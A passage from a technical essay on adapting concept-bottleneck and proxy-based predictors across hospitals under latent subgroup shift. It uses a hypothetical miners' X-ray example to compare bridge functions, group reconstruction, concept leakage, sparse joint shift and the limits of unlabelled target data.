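The reconstruction also works only if the disease rate differs between groups among patients with the same concept value, which rules out a concept that fully determines the diagnosis. This limitation matters less, because a team with such a concept doesn't need the groups and can adapt by correcting only for the change in concept prevalence.

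### When the concepts miss something

Suppose now that a shadow raises the risk of disease even among patients with scarring, perhaps because it appears when the disease is advanced.

| Disease rate among patients with scarring | Never a miner | Former miner |
|---|---|---|
| No shadow | 10% | 40% |
| Shadow | 35% | 90% |
| Average | 20% | 80% |

The averages are the same as in the original example, and so is everything about patients without scarring. The matrix A doesn't involve the disease, so it stays the same, but B changes:

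$$B=\begin{bmatrix}0.5 & 0.30\\ 0.43 & 0.266\end{bmatrix},\qquad A^{-1}B=\begin{bmatrix}-0.67 & -0.474\\ 2.6 & 1.72\end{bmatrix}.$$

The decomposition now puts the groups' disease rates at 8% and 97% instead of 20% and 80%, and their rates of living in the district at 29% and 63% instead of 20% and 70%. All four new rates are possible, so the error can't be detected from the results alone.

In this example, the next step does show that something is wrong. Only 25% of P's patients without a shadow live in the district, which is below both reconstructed rates, so the second group's share of these patients comes out at −12%. But sampling error can also produce impossible shares, so a team might attribute this one to chance.

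| Predicted chance of disease at Q | Shadow | No shadow |
|---|---|---|
| P's predictor, unadapted | 35.4% | 12.3% |
| Bridge function with concepts | 74.5% | 38.2% |
| Reconstructed groups, negative share kept | 61.6% | 24.7% |
| True rate | 61.6% | 24.7% |

The bridge function overestimates the risk by about 13 points for both kinds of patient. For patients without a shadow, its estimate is less accurate than the unadapted predictor's.

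The reconstruction makes the right predictions even though it gets the groups wrong. It estimates that the second group makes up 11% of Q's patients, but 80% are former miners. The predictions are still right because the wrong rates cancel out, as the sampling errors did earlier. If the team replaced the −12% with zero, the prediction for patients with a shadow would be 71%.

### Can the data reveal the failure?

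Alabdulmohsin and colleagues say that assumptions like mediation typically cannot be tested, because nobody observes the group. The next table illustrates this with two different sets of patients with scarring.

| | Mediation fails: group 1 | Mediation fails: group 2 | Mediation holds: group 1 | Mediation holds: group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients | 50% | 50% | 53% | 47% |
| Lives in the district | 20% | 70% | 29% | 63% |
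| Has a shadow | 40% | 80% | 32% | 91% |
| Disease rate, no shadow | 10% | 40% | 8% | 97% |
| Disease rate, shadow | 35% | 90% | 8% | 97% |

Apart from rounding, both sets produce the same proportion of patients with each combination of address, shadow and disease. The team could not work out which description is true, however much data they collected on these patients. Without mediation, there are nine unknown figures and only seven independent proportions to determine them. The method gets a single answer only by assuming that the disease rate in each group is the same with and without a shadow.

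The team can check this by repeating the decomposition for patients without scarring. That would give district rates of 20% and 70%, which don't match 29% and 63%. If Q records addresses, the team can also check the reconstruction against them. The reconstruction implies that 33% of Q's patients live in the district, but 60% do. A third check is to compare the bridge function with the score based on the proxy alone, which doesn't assume mediation. Here their predictions for patients with a shadow are 74.5% and 61.6%. Such disagreements could also come from a bad proxy or a small sample.

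Completeness is a more familiar test, but it is less useful here. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, calls a list of concepts complete if the input adds almost no information about the label once the concepts are known. A team can check this because it doesn't involve the group, but it isn't the same as mediation. In the original cough example, where mediation holds exactly, 60% of P's scarred patients with a shadow have the disease, compared with 35% of those without one. The concept fails the test because the shadow helps identify who was a miner, and the correction relies on that difference.

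### What trained concepts carry besides their names

The discussion so far has assumed that a person records the concept. In a trained bottleneck model, a network estimates it, and the estimate can carry information about the label that the true concept doesn't contain, which is called leakage. If the network gives one patient a 70% chance of scarring and another 80%, the difference may reflect a larger shadow instead of clearer scarring.

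Leakage can occur even when the concepts are useless for the task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a model to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so the true answer to both was always "no". One network learned the concepts without seeing the odd or even labels, and a second predicted those labels from the first network's probabilities. The second network was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities depended on how much each digit looked like a four or a five, which helped to identify the digit.

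Leakage can be much greater when a concept is missing. In a simulation by the same researchers, the label was whether at least two of three numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. A network given the true values of those two concepts reached an AUROC of 0.875. A jointly trained bottleneck model reached 0.999, because its estimates of the two concepts also carried information about the third number.

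Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with mutual information, written I, which is the amount that one variable reveals about another. For concept i, their main score is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i;\,y) - I(c_i;\,y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where ĉ is the estimated concept, c the true one, and H(y) the total uncertainty about the label. A score of zero means that the estimate reveals no more about the label than the true concept does. A second score measures how much more the estimates reveal about each other than the true concepts do.

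Leakage can go undetected if you measure only ordinary accuracy. Two of the models that Parisini and colleagues trained on simulated data predicted over 99% of concepts and about 99% of labels correctly. When they replaced the estimated concepts with true values, one model was as accurate as a predictor trained on true concepts, but the other was 30 points less accurate. Across eight versions of five datasets, the correlation between the main score and this gap in accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

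Removing a large share of the concepts from each dataset increased leakage in 14 of the 15 comparisons. For the bird photographs and a set of skin-lesion images, the true values of the remaining concepts were enough to predict about 84% of labels, down from almost all labels with the full set of concepts.

A low leakage score doesn't guarantee that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a score of only 0.002 for a design that predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. By comparison, the average scores were 0.052 for a standard bottleneck and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers, as CUDA does. A probabilistic version scored 0.108. These figures come from one training run per model. The scores are also estimates, and Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based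 Methods* that the stability of their own measure depended on the classifier used to compute it.

### Is leakage always bad?

Leakage makes explanations harder to trust. A doctor who reads "scarring: 80%" doesn't know how much of that number reflects scarring. The strictest view is that an estimate should contain only information about its concept. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) calls such an estimate minimal.

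Espinosa Zarlenga objects that concept lists are usually incomplete, so a model with no leakage has to give up accuracy. He trained models on the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. A model restricted to those concepts identified 47.6% of birds correctly, and a second model identified 73.3%. The second model had 500 additional unnamed units, and its training penalised wrong labels that it predicted after its concept estimates were replaced with the true values. The two models recognised the named concepts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.939 and 0.937.

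The second model also used the named concepts in much the same way. Of the five units with the most weight for a species, an average of 4.3 were the same in both models. Two restricted models that differed only in their random starting points shared an average of 4.5. This is good evidence that leakage doesn't have to stop a model from using its concepts, but a user still doesn't know what the 500 other units represent.

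Those unnamed units become a problem when the images change, because the network still computes their values from an image it may misread. A doctor can correct the estimate for "scarring" but not these values. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can severely weaken human corrections on shifted data, citing *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025).

Leakage can help or hurt the correction at hospital Q. It would help if the estimate of scarring also included information about the part of the X-ray that the radiologist's note left out. In the example where mediation fails, that part is the shadow. A real X-ray shows much more than one shadow, so an estimate could include the shadow's effect on the risk and still leave other features that distinguish the groups.

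But training a network for accuracy at P does not specifically push it to learn that. Suppose its estimate carries so much extra information that it amounts to P's predicted risk for each X-ray. Among P's patients with the same estimate, the X-ray then provides no further information about the disease, so the concept passes the familiar test for completeness. One simple solution to the bridge equation assigns everyone with the same estimate the disease rate among P's patients with that estimate, whatever their address. Averaging these values over Q's patients returns P's unadapted prediction, so the correction does nothing. It fails because the estimate accounts for the X-ray's information about the disease only in P's mix of groups, while mediation has to hold within each group.

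### Do concepts mean what their names say?

Many newer bottleneck models are post-hoc, which means researchers add the concepts to an already trained network. The concept labels come from other images or from a vision-language model, which relates images to text. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these concepts match their names. The test uses computer-drawn objects in 36 classes defined by shape, colour and texture, so the true concepts are known.

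Each model predicted the class in two ways. One predictor learned from the estimated concepts and could adapt to their errors. The other applied the correct rule, such as "red, striped and square", and could succeed only if each estimate represented the concept it was named after.

| Source of the concept labels | Concepts correct | Classes correct, learned predictor | Classes correct, correct rule |
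|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned predictor was almost perfect every time, even with concepts from Grounding DINO, on which the correct rule did little better than guessing. In a separate test on photographs, meaningless random directions in the network's space gave about the same accuracy as an equal number of named concepts. High label accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is true.

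Random errors in the labels did almost no harm because, unlike systematic errors, they tend to cancel out during training. If a labelling model reports a boat whenever it detects water, a network trained on its labels learns to predict a boat wherever there is water. Grounding DINO had learned from natural photographs and often failed to recognise simple shapes on a white background, so its result is probably an extreme case.

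Schmalwasser and colleagues propose two warning signs. The first is the correlation between label errors and the network's internal features. Grounding DINO looked better by this measure than the other two labelling models, even though the correct rule did worst with its concepts. The second, which was more useful, is how well a trained classifier can tell the images used to learn the concepts from the images in the task. The better it separated them, the larger the concept errors were, with a correlation above 0.9. A team can use this check without concept labels for its own images.

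### Quality for transfer and quality for explanation

The correction at Q doesn't use the concept's name, so a false name would ruin an explanation but leave A and B unchanged. The radiology-report embeddings that Tsai and colleagues used can serve as the concept even though no doctor could read them. If software computes a concept from the X-ray alone, the concept has the same relation to the X-ray at both hospitals, whatever its name.

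Random errors have the opposite effect. They barely harmed Schmalwasser and colleagues' explanations, but they break mediation. Suppose that mediation holds for true scarring, but radiologists at both hospitals misreport it for a random 10% of patients. Some patients whose notes report scarring then have none, and whether they have a shadow helps to identify them. Among former miners whose notes report scarring, 77% of those with a shadow have the disease, compared with 70% of those without one.

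The bridge function would then predict a risk of 57.9% for Q's patients with a shadow and 37.4% for those without one. The true rates are 55.9% and 32.8%. The errors are modest because scarring explains only part of the link between the shadow and the disease in this example, but a larger sample wouldn't remove them.

### Does the corrected predictor still explain itself?

Parisini and colleagues call a bottleneck model interpretable if its output can be traced uniquely to the values of meaningful concepts. The corrected predictor doesn't meet this standard. For a patient with scarring and a shadow, the risk is 60% at P and 78% at Q. The concept is the same in both cases, and the difference comes from a group that nobody has recorded.

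If mediation holds, the team can still write the prediction as a set of explanations, one per group:

$$q(y \mid x) = \sum_u q(u \mid x) \sum_c p(c \mid x,u)\,p(y \mid c,u).$$

The reconstruction gives a patient at Q with a shadow a 91% chance of belonging to the second group. In that group, such a patient has a 60% chance of scarring and a 60% risk of disease, compared with 20% and 12% in the first group. A doctor could follow this reasoning but would ask what the groups are.

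The team can describe the groups by how they differ in the recorded data. The second group has more shadows and more often lives in the mining district, which might suggest mining. That is only a guess, and it has no basis if mediation fails. In the earlier example, the predictions stayed exactly right while the reconstructed groups had the wrong disease rates, addresses and shares. So good predictions at Q wouldn't show that the explanation is correct.

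A concept's contribution is also harder to interpret than it looks. For a patient at P with a shadow, finding scarring raises the risk from 31% to 60%. If the chance that the patient was a miner stayed at 40%, the risk would rise only to 44%. The other 16 points come from scarring being evidence that the patient was a miner. A doctor who attributed the whole increase to the scarring itself would overstate its effect.

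Espinosa Zarlenga argues that partial explanations are still useful, because experts also explain some of their decisions only partly. That is a fair defence of the reconstruction if the team reports how much of a prediction depends on the unnamed groups. The bridge function explains less, because it gives only predictions.

### Collecting better concepts

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues hope that their results will encourage people to collect data with suitable concepts and proxies from the start. Much existing data isn't suitable. In Koh and colleagues' bird data, for instance, the label determines the concepts, so nobody can learn from such data whether concepts would act as mediators in data from real patients.

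A hospital can avoid this by asking radiologists to record concepts from the film alone, before they know the diagnosis. A second radiologist can read some of the films independently. If each radiologist is wrong about scarring on 10% of the films, and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on 18% of them. The hospital can use the rate of disagreement to estimate the error rate.

Specialists can also say what else on the X-ray would change their opinion once they knew about the scarring. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest a way to decide when to ask them. If a model predicts the label better from estimated concept probabilities than from yes-or-no concepts, the concept list may need revising. But each new concept reduces the differences between X-rays with the same concept values, so the team should check that it can still invert A reliably.

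The most direct check is to record the group for a sample of patients. P could ask 100 patients with scarring whether they had ever worked in a mine. About 50 would be former miners, 40 with a shadow and 10 without. If mediation failed as in the earlier example, about 36 of the 40 would have the disease, compared with 4 of the 10. A gap that large would be very unlikely if the shadow made no difference. Detecting smaller failures would take more patients.

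Alabdulmohsin and colleagues didn't test their method with concepts that fail to mediate. If the team can't ask, it can calculate how much such a failure would matter. For the bridge function, the team can suppose that a shadow raises the disease risk of patients with scarring by δ in both groups. It subtracts δ from the disease rate of P's scarred patients with a shadow and solves for the bridge as before. It then adds back 0.57δ, because 57% of Q's patients with a shadow have scarring.

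With the original cough data, each 10-point increase in δ lowers the predicted risk by about four points for patients with a shadow and three for the rest. If specialists are confident that the direct effect of a shadow is between 0 and 10 points, the team can report a risk of 52% to 56% for Q's patients with a shadow, before allowing for sampling error.

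## What if more than one part of the data changes?

In their 2022 preprint, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues present their method as the answer to the open question of how to use concept bottleneck models when the distributions of inputs and labels both shift. The method answers it for shifts that come entirely from a change in the proportions of the hidden groups. Such a change can make shadows, scarring, addresses and disease more or less common at Q than at P, and can also alter the relations between them.

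In the cough example, shadow, scarring, address and disease can combine in 16 ways, so describing a hospital's patients takes 15 independent proportions. Under latent subgroup shift, one number, the share of former miners, determines how all 15 change. Real hospitals can also differ in their X-ray machines, treatments and how staff take notes.

The answer also has less to do with concept bottleneck models than the question suggests, because the method uses recorded concepts and doesn't adapt a trained bottleneck model.

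### Several hidden factors

Suppose mining, smoking and damp housing all affect both the X-ray and the disease, and neither hospital recorded any of them. The theorem still applies if the team treats each combination of factors as a separate group. Three yes-or-no factors make eight groups, so the proxy and the X-ray must each have at least eight distinguishable values.

The team could combine three proxies, one for each factor. Suppose each proxy is 50 percentage points more common when its factor is present, as address is for mining. If the hospitals differ only in how common one factor is, the difference appears in the proxies at half its true size. If they differ only in how often all three factors occur together, while every factor and every pair of factors stays equally common, the difference appears at one-eighth of its true size. The team would then have to multiply the observed difference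 by eight, which also multiplies its sampling error by eight.

Some groups will also be very small. If each factor independently affects 10% of P's patients, one patient in 1,000 has all three, or about ten in a dataset of 10,000. If each factor independently affects half of Q's patients, one in eight has all three, so that group's weight is 125.

Even a proxy with enough categories can fail if its distribution in one group is a weighted average of its distributions in the others. In a counterexample by Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues, group shares of 60%, 30% and 10% produce the same proxy distribution as shares of 50%, 33% and 17%, but the causal effect is 0.39 in one case and 0.367 in the other.

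A factor that hasn't changed may still have to be part of the definition of the groups. Suppose smoking is as common among miners at Q as among miners at P, and the same holds for other patients. Smoking then needs no weight of its own. But if it affects both the shadow and the disease, a shadow on a scarred miner's X-ray is evidence that he smokes, and so evidence of disease. Mediation then fails unless the groups are also defined by smoking.

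### Groups that the source never saw

Suppose Q also treats former shipyard workers who breathed asbestos, and P has never had such a patient. Their weight would be their share at Q divided by their share at P, which is zero. More fundamentally, P's records contain no disease rate for these patients, so a weight would have nothing to multiply. Tsai and colleagues exclude this case by assumption, as the 2023 theorem does.

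If shipyard workers make up 20% of Q's patients with a shadow, and the other 80% have the 55.9% risk calculated earlier, the overall risk could be anywhere from 44.7% to 64.7%. Without an assumption about the new group, more unlabelled X-rays wouldn't narrow that range. If the new group's X-rays look unlike any at P, the team can at least set those patients aside. If they look like the miners' X-rays, and the shipyard workers live in the same district, the correction counts them as miners.

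The same problem can be harder to notice when the hidden factor is continuous. If miners at P worked underground for at most 20 years and some at Q for 40, a smooth bridge function will still return a value for the longer exposures. That value depends on the shape of the function, because P has no patients with exposures that long to check it against.

The missing group is easier to handle when its label is part of its definition, as in the Waterbirds source with no waterbirds on land. The 2025 paper on an unobservable source subpopulation studies this kind of gap. The team knows what landbirds on land look like, so any land photographs in the target that those birds can't account for must show waterbirds. The team still has to estimate how many there are, which is difficult when some waterbirds look like landbirds. Even perfectly identifying the shipyard workers wouldn't give their disease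 rate, because their group isn't defined by whether they have the disease.

### Changes within a group

So far, everything within a group has stayed the same. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues and Tsai and colleagues both assume this, but neither correction uses the whole assumption. The steps of each calculation show which relations can change without making the correction wrong. The results below are derived from those steps, and neither team states them as theorems.

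The argument for the bridge function relies on only two relations from P: the disease rate for each concept and group, p(y | c, u), and the relation between address and group, p(w | u). These must be the same at both hospitals, but p(x | u) and p(c | x, u) can change. The team observes how X-rays, scarring and addresses occur together at Q, so it doesn't need to take those relations from P.

Mediation and the proxy's independence must still hold within each group at Q. Positivity must also hold for each combination of group and concept. If scarring becomes possible in a group that never had it at P, the team has no disease rate for that combination, even though it has seen the group before.

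The 2023 method relies on different relations. It infers the group shares from Q's X-rays, so p(x | u) must stay fixed. It then uses P's disease rate for each group and X-ray, so p(y | x, u) must also stay fixed. It doesn't use addresses or notes from Q, so those can change freely.

Suppose Q's X-ray machine also shows a shadow in a fifth of the patients whose films would have been clear at P. Shadows now appear on 66.7% of Q's films. The weight equations treat the increase as a result of mining, so they give an estimate that all of Q's patients are former miners, when the true share is 80%. The table shows how this and three other changes affect the predicted risk for patients with a shadow, assuming unlimited data.

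| Change at Q, besides the mix of groups | True risk | Reconstructed groups | Bridge function |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 55.9% | 55.9% |
| The machine shows more shadows | 53.0% | 60.0% | 53.0% |
| 50% of miners live in the district, not 70% | 55.9% | 55.9% | 39.8% |
| Radiologists miss half of all scarring | 55.9% | 55.9% | 42.1% |
| Disease is half as common among scarred miners | 33.9% | 55.9% | 55.9% |

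The bridge function is therefore the better choice when the images change, and the reconstruction is better when the proxies or notes change. In principle, Q could use a different kind of image, such as a CT scan, because the bridge depends only on address and scarring. But a more detailed image is more likely to show something about the disease that the radiologist's note leaves out. If it does, mediation fails at Q.

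The missed scarring shows that the team can't adapt to every change in p(c | x, u). If better ventilation means that fewer miners develop scarring, the bridge still works, because scarred patients have the same disease rate as before. But if scarring is as common as before and radiologists record it less often, the bridge fails because the meaning of the note has changed. Some patients without a note are now scarred, and their disease rate is higher than that of P's unscarred patients.

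Alabdulmohsin and colleagues asked whether observing the concepts at Q would reduce the error of their estimate. Recording both concepts and proxies there could also help by allowing a comparison of the two corrections. In the machine example, Q's addresses imply that 80% of patients are miners, while its X-rays imply 100%, so at least one assumption must be false. Agreement is weaker evidence that the assumptions hold, because the two methods also agree in the last row of the table, where both are wrong by 22 points.

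Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues prove a related result for causal effects across several hospitals. Their result allows the population to affect the treatment directly, not just through the hidden group, as long as the distribution of the outcome given treatment and group stays fixed. For example, if the treatment is smoking, it may be more common at Q among both miners and other patients. In their appendix, Tsai and colleagues similarly observe that the proof for their method with several sources doesn't need inputs to look the same within a group at every hospital.

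This doesn't fully cover a new X-ray machine, because the extra shadows appear on the films of lower-risk patients, so a shadow signals less risk than before. Among miners with a shadow at Q, the disease rate falls from 60% to 58.6%. The bridge from several sources then predicts 54.2% instead of 53.0%. The error is small here, but the concept-based bridge avoids it, which is an advantage of having concepts from Q.

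### Sparse joint shift

Other researchers have tried to allow inputs and labels to change together without a hidden group. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, propose sparse joint shift. The label and a few input features may change together in any way, but given those, the other features keep their distribution:

$$q(x_{\text{rest}} \mid x_{\text{shifted}}, y) = p(x_{\text{rest}} \mid x_{\text{shifted}}, y).$$

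Their example is a company whose customers have become more likely to leave in some states and less likely in others, while those who leave in a given state look the same as before. This is close to Sun and colleagues' assumption about a label and a recorded attribute, but here the team sees the attribute in the target data and doesn't have to know in advance which feature has shifted.

The method, SEES, looks for a way to reweight the source inputs so that they resemble the target inputs, using weights that depend only on the label and at most m features. Chen and colleagues prove that these weights are unique if the remaining features differ enough between labels. Since it may not be known which features have shifted, this must hold when both the true set and any other set of the same size are held fixed. The condition fails when more than half of the features may shift, because the two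 sets can then include every feature.

One demonstration of SEES uses Covid-19 test records. In the source data, 40% of both younger and older people tested positive. In the target data, created by resampling, 50% of younger people and 80% of older people did. SEES identified age as the shifted feature and estimated that the model's accuracy had changed by 16.7 points, compared with a true change of 15.5. A label-shift method estimated a change of 26.3 points, and a covariate-shift method estimated 1.6.

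They also tested SEES on real differences between US states and between years. For predicting employment, its estimates of the change in accuracy were typically off by about 3 points, compared with 5.2 for both older methods. The headline claim of a 66% smaller error is for the better version of SEES against the covariate-shift method on the insurance data. Against the label-shift method on the same data, the error was 19% smaller, and the other version of SEES did slightly worse.

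Chen and colleagues estimate how well an existing model performs, and leave the building of robust models as an open question. Tasche (2023), in *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification*, derives the corrected prediction:

$$q(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x)\,\frac{q(y \mid x_{\text{shifted}})}{p(y \mid x_{\text{shifted}})}.$$

This applies the label-shift correction separately for each value of the shifted features. In the Covid example, the weights for an older person are 0.8/0.4 = 2 for "positive" and 0.2/0.6 ≈ 0.33 for "negative". If the original model gives that person a 30% chance of being positive, the corrected chance is 72%. For a younger person with the same original estimate, it is 39%.

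The team can find those weights without labels only if the remaining features carry information about the label. Tasche shows that the method fails if the shifted features already hold all the information the input contains about the label. The hidden-group methods have a similar problem when a concept records everything on the X-ray.

Tasche also shows when the extra generality is unnecessary. Suppose the age distribution has changed, but people of a given age have the same mix of other features as before. The team can check this without labels. If so, then under the same condition on the remaining features, sparse joint shift and covariate shift either both hold or both fail. A team that believes either one holds can then use the simpler covariate-shift method.

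If both hospitals had recorded who was a miner, latent subgroup shift would be a sparse joint shift, with mining as the shifted feature. Recording the address instead isn't enough. Among diseased patients who live in the mining district, 64% of those at P and 72% of those at Q have a shadow, because a larger share of them are miners at Q.

### Stable summaries and stable causes

Generalized label shift looks for something stable inside the input. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, which appeared in 2020, defines it as a condition on a summary z = g(x) of the input:

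$$q(z \mid y) = p(z \mid y).$$

The images of a class may change a great deal as long as the distribution of their summaries doesn't. A constant summary always meets this condition but is useless for prediction. If the same rule determines the label from the input in both populations, that rule also meets the condition, and it predicts the label perfectly. It is hard to find an informative summary without target labels. Unlabelled target data can rule out a candidate if no mixture of the source classes reproduces its distribution in the target, but a match doesn't prove that the candidate meets the condition.

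With a suitable summary z, the team can apply the label-shift correction to z and recover q(y | z). This may be less informative than q(y | x), because z can leave out useful information. Concepts are natural candidates for z, but they don't have the required property under latent subgroup shift, because their distribution given y changes. In the original cough example, 50% of diseased patients have scarring at P and 70% at Q.

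Some methods allow both the label proportions and the appearance of each class to change. *Optimal Transport for Conditional Domain Matching and Label Shift* (2020) presents one called MARS, for "match and reweight strategy". MARS estimates the target's label proportions partly by matching target classes to source classes, and it did better than competing methods on several adaptation problems. Such matching assumes that each target class still resembles its source counterpart more than it resembles the other source classes. If diseased patients at Q looked like P's healthy patients, matching by resemblance would swap the labels.

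Javidian (2026), in *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation*, keeps only the relation between the label and its Markov blanket fixed. The blanket consists of the label's direct causes, its direct effects and the other causes of those effects. Once these are known, no other variable helps predict the label. Everything outside the blanket may change. In one simulation, variables outside the blanket reversed their relation to the label. A model restricted to the blanket had a typical error of 1.02, compared with 10.03 for a model that used all the variables.

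This is simple and powerful when the target data contain the whole blanket. In the cough example, the blanket consists of scarring and the hidden group, and the data from Q don't include the group. Scarring alone is not enough, because 50% of scarred patients have the disease at P and 76% at Q. The bridge function starts from the same stable relation, p(y | c, u), and uses the proxy to make up for the missing group.

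| Approach | What must stay fixed | Data needed from Q | What the team can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed groups | Inputs given group; label given input and group | Inputs | Label given input |
| Bridge with concepts | Proxy given group; label given concept and group | Inputs, concepts, proxies | Label given input |
| Sparse joint shift | Other features given shifted features and label | All features | Label given input |
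| Generalized label shift | Summary given label | Inputs | Label given summary |
| Stable Markov blanket | Label given blanket | The blanket | Label given blanket |

### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

None of the five approaches can account for the halved disease rate among scarred miners. Suppose Q has a treatment that stops scarring from developing into the disease. The treatment doesn't change patients' X-rays, notes or addresses, so any method that uses only these data must give the same answer with or without it. But the true risk for patients with a shadow is 55.9% without the treatment and 33.9% with it.

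The team can't estimate how wrong its predictions are either. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that estimating the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the target is possible only if the assumptions about the shift, together with the available data, determine q(y | x) uniquely. Otherwise, the unlabelled data fit two possible targets on which the same classifier has different accuracies.

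The same paper shows that it isn't enough to know that the shift is either covariate shift or label shift, without knowing which. Suppose shadows appear in 33% of P's X-rays and 40% of another hospital's. Both explanations fit the X-rays perfectly, but under covariate shift 31% of the other hospital's patients with a shadow have the disease, as at P, while under label shift 63% do.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reviews impossibility theorems by Ben-David and others, one of which shows that adaptation can fail even under covariate shift, and even if a single predictor would do well in both populations. The survey adds that the situation can be drastically different when the team has some target labels.

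### What a few labels from Q could add

Adapting a model with a few labelled target cases is an established problem, which Rahiminasab and colleagues call few-shot domain adaptation. Chen and colleagues describe using a few target labels as a natural next step for research on sparse joint shift.

A few labels are not nearly enough to train an X-ray model, but they can test the relation that the correction takes from P. For Q's patients with both scarring and a shadow, the bridge function predicts that 78% have the disease, but with the new treatment, 39% do. Among 20 of these patients, the team would expect to find about 16 cases if the bridge function were right and about 8 if the treatment had halved the rate. The team can use the concepts to help choose which patients to diagnose.

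The same 20 diagnoses could also help correct the prediction if the team had good reason to think only scarred miners' risk had changed. Nearly all of these patients are miners, so their disease rate estimates that risk with a typical error of about 11 percentage points. The corrected risk for everyone with a shadow would then typically be within about six points of the true 33.9%, compared with an error of 22 points before. If risks had also changed among unscarred patients, the team would need labels from them too.

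The team has to choose patients at random within the category it is testing. If Q had diagnoses only for patients whose doctors already suspected the disease, the disease rate among them would be too high, so a treatment that works could look as if it had changed nothing.
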